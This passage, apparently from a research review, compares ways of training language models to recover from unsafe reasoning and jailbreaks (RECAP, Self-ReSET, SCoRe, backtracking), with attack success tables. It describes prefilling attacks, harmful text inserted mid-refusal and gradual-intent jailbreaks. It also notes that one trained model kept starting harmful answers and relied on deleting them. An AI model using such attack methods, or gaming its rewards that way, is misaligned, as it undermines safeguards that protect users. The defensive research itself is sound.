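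Several other providers openly allow prefilling. DeepSeek offers it as a test feature for both the answer and the reasoning trace. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* recommends it for keeping a model to one language or character. It also lists protection against jailbreaks as a use, since whoever controls the opening of a response can make it safe. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes the same feature for its Qwen models, and Huawei Cloud documented it in August 2026 for models it hosts, including one from DeepSeek.

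A company whose service rejects prefilled text has good reason to train mainly on its model's own failures. If it accepts prefilled text or releases the model's weights, it also needs to train on unsafe text that the model didn't write.

### Average-case and worst-case coverage

Training has good average-case coverage if the model does well on the mixture of unsafe states that it meets in use. It has good worst-case coverage if there is no kind of state in which the model does badly, however rare that kind may be. A toy example with invented numbers shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that a company trains a model mostly on foreign prefixes and then offers it as a hosted service:

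| Kind of unsafe state | Share in training | Share in use | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening written by someone else | 90% | 5% | 96% |
| The model's own slip after a plain request | 9% | 60% | 70% |
| The model's own text after a jailbreak prompt | 1% | 35% | 40% |

The overall recovery rate is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares. On a test that resembles the training data, it is

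0.90 × 96% + 0.09 × 70% + 0.01 × 40% = 93%.

In use, the same model recovers much less often:

0.05 × 96% + 0.60 × 70% + 0.35 × 40% = 61%.

The share of unsafe states that end in harm rises from 7% to 39%, although the model has not changed. The size of the increase depends on how well the corrections it learned generalize to its own text. If the model had learned nothing that helped with its own text, and recovered in only 5% of those cases, its overall recovery rate in use would be about 10%.

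In this example, the jailbreak states make the coverage measure C from imitation learning 0.35/0.01, or 35. The failure rate in use can therefore be at most 35 times the rate in training. That limit is over 200%, which is no help because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. If the training data had contained no jailbreak states, C would have been infinite. C is deliberately pessimistic because it doesn't count anything the model learns in one kind of state that helps in another.

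Now suppose that the company trains a second model mostly on its own failures. It recovers from 85% of foreign openings, 90% of its own slips and 65% of the jailbreak states. Which model is better depends on who uses it:

| | Trained mostly on foreign text | Trained mostly on its own failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service (shares as above) | 61% | 81% |
| Downloadable model (90% foreign openings, 5% of each other kind) | 92% | 84% |
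| Attacker picks the weakest kind | 40% | 65% |

An attacker can go straight to the kind of state in which the model is weakest, regardless of the shares in the first two rows, and can try again if the model recovers. If the attempts are independent and each reaches an unsafe state, three attempts produce at least one harmful answer 94% of the time with the first model and 73% with the second.

The 65% figure is the worst rate among the kinds of state that researchers thought to test, and the rate for other kinds could be lower. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' two models based on DeepSeek-R1's output gave safe answers at least 82% of the time on each of four sets of jailbreak prompts. On a further test, in which the harmful purpose enters gradually through apparently harmless reasoning, the two models gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time.

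Recovery rates can also mislead when a developer compares two versions of the same model. Of every 100 unsafe states that the first model in the example reaches in use, 39 end in harm. If better refusal training halves the slips after plain requests, from 60 to 30, the total falls to 70 unsafe states, of which 30 end in harm. The model has become safer, but its recovery rate has fallen from 61% to 57% because a larger share of the remaining cases are hard. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how often the model enters each kind of unsafe state.

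## What training on other models' unsafe text achieves

Training on another model's unsafe reasoning can make a model safer even on tests without prefilling. The best evidence comes from RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), Peng and colleagues' method. On one set of jailbreak prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 88.8% of the time after RECAP and 72.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Other experiments show less transfer. A model that has learned to recover from harmful openings does much worse when similar text appears later in its answer.

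### How RECAP works

"Counter-aligned" means that the prefix pushes the model towards the wrong response to that particular request. Training goes as follows:

1. The researchers collect 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems.
2. Another model writes bad reasoning. For harmful requests this is DSQwen-7B, which has had little safety training. For harmless ones it is a copy of DSQwen-7B that the researchers fine-tuned to refuse.
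3. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the software places 500 words of this reasoning at the start of the learner's reasoning trace. The remaining requests and all the maths problems start with an empty trace.
4. The learner writes 16 continuations, each with the rest of the reasoning and a final answer.
5. Other models score the final answers. A safety filter from IBM grades the answers to harmful requests. For harmless requests, a Llama model gives 0 for a refusal, 1 for a helpful answer and 0.5 if it is unclear which it is.
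6. The algorithm compares each answer with the other 15 and updates the learner only on the tokens after the prefix.

One of the harmless requests asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. The prefix contains an argument that the request is unsafe and that the model should refuse. To earn the reward, the learner has to drop that argument and explain how to stop the program. Without such examples, the learner could score well by refusing whenever a trace contained anything suspicious.

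The prefixes also restore the training signal that ordinary reinforcement learning loses when all 16 answers to a harmful request are good refusals. Suppose the learner starts inside unsafe reasoning and recovers in 12 of 16 attempts. If a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each recovery gets an advantage of 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The training curves fit this explanation. On jailbreak prompts, ordinary reinforcement learning was ahead at first, but its progress slowed while RECAP kept improving and overtook it.

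### What RECAP achieved

Peng and colleagues trained DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B, two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The comparison models used the same requests and the same algorithm, DAPO, without prefixes. The table shows the percentage of safe answers:

| Test | 8B, ordinary training | 8B, RECAP | 14B, ordinary training | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
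| The same requests with unsafe reasoning prefilled | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak prompts | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress prompts | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |

Peng and colleagues tested on WildJailbreak and Fortress, two collections of jailbreak prompts, without prefilling anything. The 8B model's gains also persisted with a pass-or-fail safety reward and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

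The first row comes closest to testing the slips a model makes after an ordinary request, but the counts are too small to show much. Out of 313 requests, the 8B model went from about ten unsafe answers to one, and the 14B model gave about three with either method.

The jailbreak results are more informative because there the model wrote all of its own reasoning. It could have improved by recovering from unsafe reasoning more often or by starting it less often. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether traces contained self-reflection, such as revising an earlier claim or recognising an unsafe statement. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of the 14B model's traces contained self-reflection after RECAP, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. The difference suggests that the model recovered more often, but a trace can contain self-reflection without becoming unsafe. To calculate a recovery rate,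 the researchers would have needed to identify the traces that became unsafe.

The recovery skill also held up against stronger interference. When the researchers replaced the 8B model's entire reasoning trace, so that it could recover only in its answer, it stayed safe 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. When they repeatedly made it start again from the same bad reasoning, it was safe 97.4% of the time after three rounds, while the model with ordinary training had fallen to 69.7%.

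The training prefixes came from DSQwen-7B and the test prefixes from DSQwen-1.5B, so the skill transferred from one source to another. However, both source models and both learners had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Their reasoning probably has a similar style, so the prefixes may have been quite familiar to the learners even though other models wrote them. The experiment doesn't show how well RECAP would work with prefixes from an unrelated model.

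### Which prefixes work best

Peng and colleagues also varied the share of harmful requests that came with a prefix. These runs used the 8B model without the maths problems, and only harmful requests had prefixes. The last column gives the percentage of helpful answers to the harmless requests in Fortress, and the others give the percentage of safe answers:

| Share with a prefix | Unsafe reasoning prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | Helpful answers |
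|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| 25% | 95.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 94.4 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 94.1 |
| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 90.4 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 88.8 |

They chose 50% as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness, although 75% protected best against jailbreaks. They argue that at 100% the model fails to learn how to begin safe reasoning by itself, but the results only weakly support this. The model did worse on jailbreaks at 100% than at 75%, but slightly better than at 50%, and it gave safe answers to 98.7% of plain harmful requests at both 50% and 100%.

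The last row is strong evidence of transfer. That model was never trained to answer a harmful request from an empty trace, yet it beat ordinary training on both sets of jailbreak prompts, where every trace started empty. In the 25% row, by contrast, safety with prefilled reasoning rose by nearly 8 points while the jailbreak scores hardly changed. A developer who tested only with prefilled text would have seen a large improvement and could easily have assumed it applied to jailbreaks too.

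Lengthening the prefixes from 100 to 500 words raised safety on WildJailbreak from 73.9% to 83.7%, but at 700 words it fell to 80.6%. On Fortress, the 700-word prefixes produced the safest model, but it was also less helpful. Differences of a few points may be noise. Models given ordinary training scored 72.9%, 69.2% and 63.4% on WildJailbreak in three experiments with somewhat different set-ups.

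The quality of the reasoning in the prefix mattered far more. In a separate comparison, safety on WildJailbreak was 89.5% with unsafe prefixes, 63.4% without prefixes and only 33.9% with safe ones. Peng and colleagues explain that a model given a safe prefix can earn the reward by following it, so it never learns to correct anything. The benefit of RECAP therefore depends on starting the learner from text that would lead it to fail, and doesn't come from practice at continuing other models' text.

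In this comparison, the unsafe training prefixes came from DSQwen-1.5B, which also supplied the test prefixes. The trained model answered 96.8% of the prefilled requests safely, compared with 98.7% in the main experiment, where the training prefixes came from DSQwen-7B. So there is no sign that taking the training and test prefixes from different but closely related models did any harm.

### When harmful text appears later in the answer

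Changing where harmful text appears in a response can do more damage than changing where the text comes from. Lyu and colleagues cut off a refusal at a random point, added the beginning of a harmful answer and let the model continue. In the detective-novel example, the model might have to continue from "I can't reveal The gardener poisoned". The test follows from their theory of autoregressive consistency, which predicts that a model will continue harmful text wherever it appears.

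They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in one of three ways, using the 256 triplets from Qi and colleagues. The first used ordinary refusals. The second put the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer before each refusal, as in the basic recovery recipe. The third inserted those 50 tokens into a refusal and trained the model to start the refusal again.

In the third method, the software tries 32 random positions in each refusal and keeps the one where the current model seems least likely to recover. Its score for a position is

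(average log probability of the next harmful tokens) − (average log probability of the best refusal opening).

The second part of the score uses whichever of four short refusal openings is most likely under the model. If the typical probability of a token is 0.5 in the harmful continuation and 0.01 in the refusal opening, the score is −0.7 − (−4.6) = 3.9. The harmful text still comes from outside the learner, but the learner's current weaknesses determine where it is inserted. As in DAgger, the training states change as the learner changes.

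The ranges below cover harmful passages of 25, 50, 75 and 100 tokens, and give the attack success rate:

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Harmful openings | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Worst insertions | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

Training on openings transferred only partly to insertions. With 25-token passages, it prevented about 95% of the successful attacks at the start of the answer and 76% of those inside a refusal. Training on insertions transferred much better to openings, and for Llama-2 it worked nearly as well there as training on openings did. The results were similar or better for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-2-9B, however, training on insertions left the attack success rate on openings 5 to 7 points higher than training on openings did.

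One explanation is that a model trained only on openings learns to react to harmful text directly after the request, where it always appeared in training. Varying the position makes it a less useful cue. But the insertion method is also the only one of the two that searches for the model's weakest point. Lyu and colleagues did not train a model on insertions at purely random positions, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the varied positions and how much from the search.

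The opening-trained model was also more vulnerable to longer openings: attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time with 25-token openings and 20.9% with 100-token ones. All the training passages had 50 tokens. Long passages are mostly a concern with prefilling because, as Zhang, Estornell and colleagues note, strong models rarely write long harmful answers themselves.

The scoring method warrants some caution. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A model would therefore fail if it changed the subject but pass if it apologised and then resumed the instructions.

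They also tested the insertion-trained Llama-2 on jailbreak attacks in which the model wrote the whole answer itself. The success rate of an optimised suffix fell from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 harmful requests, and three other attacks, which had rarely worked before, succeeded at most 1% of the time. This is good evidence that training on text the model didn't write can help when it writes its own. But they compared the trained model with the original chat model, so the test doesn't show whether training on insertions transferred better to jailbreaks than training on openings would have.

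A model would rarely start a harmful answer in the middle of a refusal on its own, so the insertion test provides little evidence about how often natural failures occur. But it shows how much a learned correction can depend on its context. Both tests used the same kind of harmful passage, and moving the passages was enough to make the model trained on openings fail far more often.

### From the middle of a solution to the beginning

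The RECAP model that always started from a prefix during training still improved on requests without one. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of transfer more closely in mathematics. It presents PrefixRL, a method for problems that a model almost never solves. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes no progress on such a problem because every attempt gets a reward of zero.

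PrefixRL first samples answers from the model until one is correct, which may take a great many attempts. It cuts this solution off at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and has the model complete each of the resulting prefixes. Reinforcement learning then updates the model on the tokens the model added, as in RECAP. The full method also includes the original problems, but some experiments used only problems with prefixes.

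The models in those experiments still got better at the original problems. Accuracy rose first for prefixes of about the lengths used in training, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems with no prefix. This took longer when training used only very long prefixes, but the gain was measurable after 800 steps. Setlur and colleagues call this effect back-generalisation, and a lookup table could not produce it.

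The model did more than memorise the prefixes. For one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned a certain theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. During training, the model gradually switched from the theorem to an approach that had appeared in under 2% of its answers, both when continuing from prefixes and when solving the problem from the beginning. Similarly, a model that learns through RECAP to abandon unsafe reasoning partway through may also become less likely to start it.

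The effect depended on how closely the material was related. In a small experiment with three problems, the researchers rewarded the model for solving one problem while the prompt contained another problem and its solution. When both problems called for the same strategy, the model also learned to solve the one in the prompt, although it was never rewarded for doing so. Its chance of solving that problem within four attempts was 60%. An unrelated problem in the prompt made no difference. This fits the idea that a correction transfers to states that need similar changes to the weights.

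The source of the prefixes mattered less. Prefixes from Qwen3-4B worked about as well for a Llama model as its own did. This is a more demanding test than RECAP's because the two models come from different families and were trained on different data.

Setlur and colleagues also prove that prefixes need not distort the goal of training. For a fixed number of original problems, PrefixRL maximises a weighted sum of the average reward on those problems and the total reward on the prefixed ones. If a single policy achieves the highest possible value of both rewards, then every policy that maximises the sum must also achieve both, because a shortfall in either would lower the sum. To guarantee that such a policy exists, they assume that all the prefixes come from correct solutions that one policy would always write. That policy solves every problem from the start and from any point along its own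 solution.

Unsafe prefixes violate this assumption, because no perfectly safe policy would write them. One would have to assume instead that the network can learn both to refuse at the start and to recover later, which seems reasonable for a large model. Even then, the theorem describes policies that have reached the maximum, but developers worry about the rare failures of models that haven't.

PrefixRL also doesn't test the central part of recovery, which is continuing well after a mistake, because all of its prefixes are correct. It shows that practice at continuing partly written text can improve how a model begins a text. It doesn't show whether practice at recovering from other models' unsafe text would help a model recover from its own mistakes.

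### Learning from manufactured mistakes

An older study, *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), did train models on mistakes. It trained language models from scratch on artificial school maths problems. A program wrote the solutions and sometimes inserted a wrong step, followed by a special token that withdrew it. Each wrong step began to calculate a quantity before a value it depended on was known, which was also the most common error models made on these problems.

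On one set of hard problems, which needed more steps than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free training data to 94% when the program inserted a mistake half the time. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the second trained on fewer problems. The test contained no planted mistakes, so every error was the model's own. This is probably the clearest case of outside mistakes improving a model's unaided work. But the conditions were ideal, since the program's errors were of the same kind as the model's and in exactly the same format.

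The models rarely copied the mistakes, even though the training loss included them. Ye and colleagues suggest this was because each step had many possible errors. Suppose a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples contain an error there. Each correct option then appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours the most likely text will still choose a correct one. Harmful answers often start with the same few words, so this protection would be weaker in safety training, which is more reason to leave the prefix out of the loss.

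The choice of mistake also mattered. An easier method took a later step of the correct solution and presented it as an error. When the program inserted these errors 20% of the time, accuracy on the hard problems was 91.0%, almost the same as the 91.6% with real errors. At a rate of 50%, accuracy fell to 61.1%, well below that of a model trained without any errors. Many of these "mistakes" were probably valid steps in a different order, so the model was learning to retract correct work.

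Models trained only on error-free text were hard to improve afterwards. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same kind of corrections with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. Accuracy on the hard problems was then between 63% and 79%, at best about the same as before. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it took as much data as the original training.

Qi and colleagues got large gains in safety training from 256 examples, probably because corrections are easier to produce in safety than in maths. A short refusal will usually do, and most chat models can already write one. A maths model that detects an error still has to find the right step. When software detected errors from the model's activations and made it try again, accuracy on the hard problems rose by only about 2 points.

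The error detector was 99% accurate at identifying whether the model was ready to calculate a given value, but it detected only about 60% of the model's mistakes. The model's mistakes were concentrated in the cases that its activations represented badly. A safety test on other models' harmful text could similarly overstate how well a model recognises harm in its own text.

*DenoiseRL* (2026) found that a weaker outside model's mistakes were better training material for reasoning tasks than the learner's own, contrary to what these results might suggest. It starts the learner from wrong reasoning and adjusts the length of this prefix for each problem according to how often the learner recovers. Prefixes from the weaker model gave better overall performance than self-generated or random ones because they continued to disrupt the learner late in training. A learner's own errors may stop being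 a useful challenge as it improves. However, *DenoiseRL* measured how well models solved problems, and a model can improve overall while still making some of its characteristic mistakes.

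## What training on the model's own failures achieves

A model can get better at correcting the mistakes in its training data while getting worse at correcting the ones it now makes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues found this when they trained Google's Gemini models to revise their own answers to maths and programming problems (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

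### Old mistakes and new ones

In the maths experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a problem, read an instruction to fix any error in its answer, and tried again. The instruction was the same whether or not the first answer was right. Before any training, revising lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems but replaced a correct one with a wrong one on 15.8%.

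Kumar and colleagues collected wrong answers from this model, paired each with a correct answer to the same problem, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. During training, they measured how well the model corrected both a fixed set of first attempts from the original model and new first attempts of its own. It got better at correcting the fixed set, even on problems outside the training data, but much worse at correcting its own new attempts.

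The fixed set came from the same model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning barely changed the model's first-attempt accuracy, which went from 52.6% to 52.4%. Practice on an earlier version's mistakes can therefore fail to help a slightly later version. Another fault of the fine-tuning was that it taught the model to change very little when it revised.

A programming experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro shows a similar split. The first column gives the share of faulty programs by PaLM 2, an older Google model, that Gemini repaired. The other columns give its accuracy on a different set of problems, where it revised its own work:

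| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired | Own first attempt | Own second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Fixed pairs | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| The model's own current attempts (SCoRe) | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

Training on fixed pairs made the model much better at repairing programs written by another model, PaLM 2, but worse at revising its own. SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues developed, has the model practice on its current mistakes, and this helped it both revise its own programs and repair PaLM 2's. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because only the repair test used problems like those in training.

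Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts was not enough by itself. When the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the model stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a good first answer left alone earns as much as a bad one well revised. SCoRe avoids this with two stages:

1. It rewards a correct second attempt, while a KL penalty keeps the first attempts close to the original model's. The model goes on making its usual mistakes and so has something to correct.
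2. It rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total is r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), where α is a positive constant.

In the maths experiment, the trained model got 60.0% of answers right at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. Revising raised its accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas it had lowered the original model's by 11.2. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. In programming, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

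A similar bonus in safety training could reward a model for starting unsafely and then recovering. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1, so a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a higher total (1 + α) than two right answers (2). Their maths model's first attempts improved despite this incentive.

### Self-ReSET: restarting from the model's own unsafe reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues brought this approach to safety in May 2026 with Self-ReSET (Self-Recovery from Safety Error Trajectories). It works as follows:

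1. The model reasons about a batch of 64 harmful and harmless requests and answers each one 16 times.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, reads each reasoning trace and labels every token according to whether the text so far is safe. Two unsafe labels in a row count as a failure, so that a single mislabelled token doesn't trigger one.
3. The software cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the request and the prefix in a buffer with 256 places. When the buffer is full, each new prefix replaces the oldest.
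4. Training takes its next starting states from the buffer and goes back to ordinary requests when the buffer is empty.
5. The model writes 16 continuations from each stored prefix. A grader gives 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request, or for a safe and helpful answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then updates the model on the new tokens.

If a continuation fails again, the software doesn't store it. Otherwise, the buffer could fill with failures that grew out of earlier failures.

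The procedure resembles DAgger, since the learner's own behaviour determines the training states and these change as it learns. But there are important differences:

| | DAgger | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|
| States used for training | Every state the learner visits | The point where the guard first detects harm |
| What the learner receives | The expert's action in that state | A score for the finished answer |
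| Earlier data | Kept | Discarded as new failures arrive |

Discarding old data keeps the prefixes close to what the model currently writes, but the model may forget how to recover from failures it made earlier. DAgger's theoretical guarantee doesn't apply, because it relies on training on all the data collected so far.

Replacing the expert with a grader makes training harder when the model rarely recovers. The expert tells a DAgger learner what to do, while a Self-ReSET learner has to find a recovery by itself before the grader can reward it. If it has a probability p of recovering from a given prefix, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

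1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, only groups containing both successes and failures produce a training signal. With 16 attempts, 81% of groups are mixed in this way if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, but only 15% are if the chance is 1%. Cutting the trace at the first unsafe token helps because the model has little unsafe text to recover from. When every answer in a group is unsafe, *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the model an explicit safe example. This reintroduces DAgger's expert for the hardest cases.

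### The comparison with RECAP

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with RECAP, which starts from unsafe reasoning that other models wrote in advance, and with plain reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, averaged over four attempts at each:

| Model | Before training | Plain reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
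|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DSLlama-8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

The 1.6-point lead on DSLlama-8B amounts to four prompts and could easily be chance. The other two leads are about 15 points. On the Fortress jailbreak prompts, Self-ReSET led RECAP by 6 to 15 points on all three models. On plain harmful requests, the two methods were usually within a few points of each other, although on one of the two sets Qwen3-8B scored 98.1% with Self-ReSET and 84.7% with RECAP.

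Self-ReSET also scored highest on the test in which the harmful purpose enters through apparently harmless reasoning. Its scores were low, at 23.5% for DSQwen-7B and 37% for DSLlama-8B, but well above RECAP's 2% and 10.5%. The misleading reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, so models trained on their own failures recovered better from another model's text than models trained on foreign prefixes did. As with SCoRe, training on a model's own mistakes also helped with mistakes it had not made.

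Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute Self-ReSET's advantage to its use of the model's own failures, but a detail in their appendix counts against this. They generated RECAP's unsafe prefixes with DSQwen-7B, so when DSQwen-7B was the learner, RECAP also trained on text from the learner's own starting version. If the main problem were that another model wrote the prefixes, RECAP should have come closest to Self-ReSET with DSQwen-7B. Instead, it fell furthest behind with that model and came closest with DSLlama-8B, for which another model did write the prefixes.

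It is still plausible that RECAP's prefixes went out of date, because they stayed the same throughout training while Self-ReSET kept collecting new ones. The fixed first attempts in the SCoRe experiment had the same weakness.

Several other differences could also have produced the gap:

- RECAP takes the first 500 words of a trace, whereas Self-ReSET cuts at the point where the guard first detects harm.
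- Every prefix in Self-ReSET's buffer has been flagged as unsafe. RECAP relies on the source model to reason badly, and some of its traces may start safely, which Peng and colleagues found to be harmful.
- RECAP uses prefixes for half of the requests. Self-ReSET uses them whenever it has any.

Self-ReSET also used its own rebuilt version of RECAP, because the original code was not yet public. Both methods used the same requests, rewards and algorithm, but RECAP trained for six passes through the data and Self-ReSET for three. The rebuilt RECAP still did slightly worse than plain reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, whereas Peng and colleagues got 90.7% with RECAP and 80.7% without it on the smaller Qwen3-4B. This doesn't prove that the rebuilt version was faulty, because the requests, graders and model all differed. On DSLlama-8B, the rebuilt version scored 93.0%, compared with 88.8% for the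 original.

WildJailbreak also supplied some of the training requests. These were plain requests, not jailbreaks, but their topics may overlap with the test. Both methods trained on them, so the overlap should have little effect on the ranking. It matters more for the claim that Self-ReSET works against unfamiliar attacks.

Another test started the models from unsafe reasoning prefixes of different lengths. From 50-token prefixes, DSQwen-7B stayed safe 74.8% of the time after Self-ReSET and 38.9% after RECAP. From complete unsafe traces, the figures were 39.7% and 14.5%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe these as the model's own unsafe traces, but the untrained model probably produced them. All the scores for DSQwen-7B, whichever training it had received, are whole-number fractions of 131, which suggests that every version started from the same 131 traces. The untrained model also answered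 about that many of the 250 WildJailbreak prompts unsafely. If the traces did come from the untrained model, RECAP had trained DSQwen-7B on reasoning from the same model that wrote the test prefixes, and DSQwen-7B still recovered at most about half as often as it did after Self-ReSET.

Testing whether it matters that the model wrote the unsafe reasoning itself would require filling Self-ReSET's buffer with another model's unsafe reasoning, cut by the same rule, and changing nothing else. The published ablations vary the guard's threshold, the length of the test prefixes and the amount of data, but not which model wrote the prefixes. Peng and colleagues did vary the source for RECAP. With Qwen3-4B as the learner, prefixes from a small Llama model gave 89.9% on WildJailbreak, compared with 90.7% for prefixes from DSQwen-7B. Prefixes from an unrelated model family therefore worked about as well,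 but neither source was the learner itself.

### The same teacher, with different writers

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, came closer to isolating the effect of where the states come from. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a small model with safety built into its pre-training, and their student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size with ordinary pre-training. The student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position in a text. The student wrote the text in one version of the training, and the teacher wrote it in the other.

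The researchers then fine-tuned each student on maths problems, to see whether its safety would last. The figures are average attack success rates on four sets of harmful requests:

| Student's training | Before the maths | After the maths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SafeLM teaches, teacher writes | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SafeLM teaches, student writes | 0.2% | 5.2% |
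| Teacher with ordinary pre-training, student writes | 1.8% | 15.8% |

Before the maths training, the two students of SafeLM looked equally safe, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the difference between them. Afterwards, the one that had learned from its own text was three times as safe as the other. The last row shows that student-written text didn't help without the right teacher, so good starting states can't make up for a poor source of corrections.

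The two versions also used different losses, which might account for part of the result. With student-written text, the loss was the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, which heavily penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. With teacher-written text, it was the divergence from the teacher to the student, which mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. The texts were responses to a broad collection of safety-related prompts, so the experiment tested training on the student's own states in general, not recovery in particular. The benefit disappeared when at least 20% of the later fine-tuning data was harmful.

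### Planted violations and real ones

The backtracking method of Sel and colleagues, in which a model deletes its last X tokens, gives a sharper contrast between foreign and own failures. Its supervised stage trains on harmful passages that software has planted in good answers. A reinforcement learning stage then lets the model write freely, and a critic (another language model) looks for violations in what it produces. The rewards are:

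| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes a real violation and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a real violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |

Sel and colleagues trained five models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, and tested them both with harmful text inserted into the answer and on harmful requests where the model wrote everything itself. The ranges show the attack success rates across the five models:

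| Training | Harmful text inserted | Model writes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Planted violations | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| Planted violations, then the model's own | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Training on planted violations taught the models to handle inserted text almost perfectly, and the second stage, training on their own output, added no further improvement on that test. When the models wrote everything themselves, however, training on planted violations removed less than half of the harmful answers, and the second stage removed nearly all the rest. A developer who tested only with inserted text would have concluded that the second stage didn't help.

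This is the best evidence so far that a model trained to recover from text it didn't write can still fail to recover from its own failures. But the second stage changed more than the starting states. It also introduced a new objective and added about 550 hours of GPU time to the supervised stage's 250. The extra training alone can't explain the gain, because reinforcement learning without deletion barely helped. Sel and colleagues did not run the same reinforcement learning from planted violations, so it is unclear how much the origin of the mistakes contributed.

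The gain depended heavily on recovery. When the researchers prevented one of the fully trained models from using the delete command, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%. It had apparently kept starting harmful answers and learned to remove them. The rewards allow this because a deleted violation receives the same reward as a clean answer. The critic didn't have to be very accurate. With a weaker critic, which judged 82% of a set of test cases correctly instead of about 98%, the rate of harmful answers was still only 2–4%.

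### Agents: mixing the student's states with the teacher's

Language-model agents did best when they shared the turns with a stronger teacher during training. In the programming experiment of Li, Qiang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% of problems after this training, compared with 26.2% when it had always acted itself and 23.4% when it had trained only on the teacher's successful runs.

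The method reduces covariate shift but leaves a good deal of it, partly because the teacher took most of the turns in training. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. Even in those last three rounds, the chance that the student took any given five turns in a row was only about 1%, whereas in use it takes every turn. The researchers also dropped runs that ended without a valid submission, which removed some of the student's worst states from training.

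The KL divergence between student and teacher on text from the student's own runs measures the shift directly. In a smaller student, training on the teacher's runs first lowered this divergence from 0.27 to 0.10, but it later rose to about 0.13 as the student became less like its teacher in the states it reached itself. With the mixture, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

These agents had far more failures than they could learn from. The original 8-billion-parameter model solved only 7.7% of the test problems. A model with good safety training produces too few failures to learn from.

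### A safe model supplies few failures

Suppose again that a model begins a harmful answer to one harmful request in ten thousand. Self-ReSET's training data contains 1,500 harmful requests. Three passes over the data, with 16 answers per request each time, would produce 72,000 answers and about seven failures to store in a buffer that can hold 256. With so few failures, training on them would be almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

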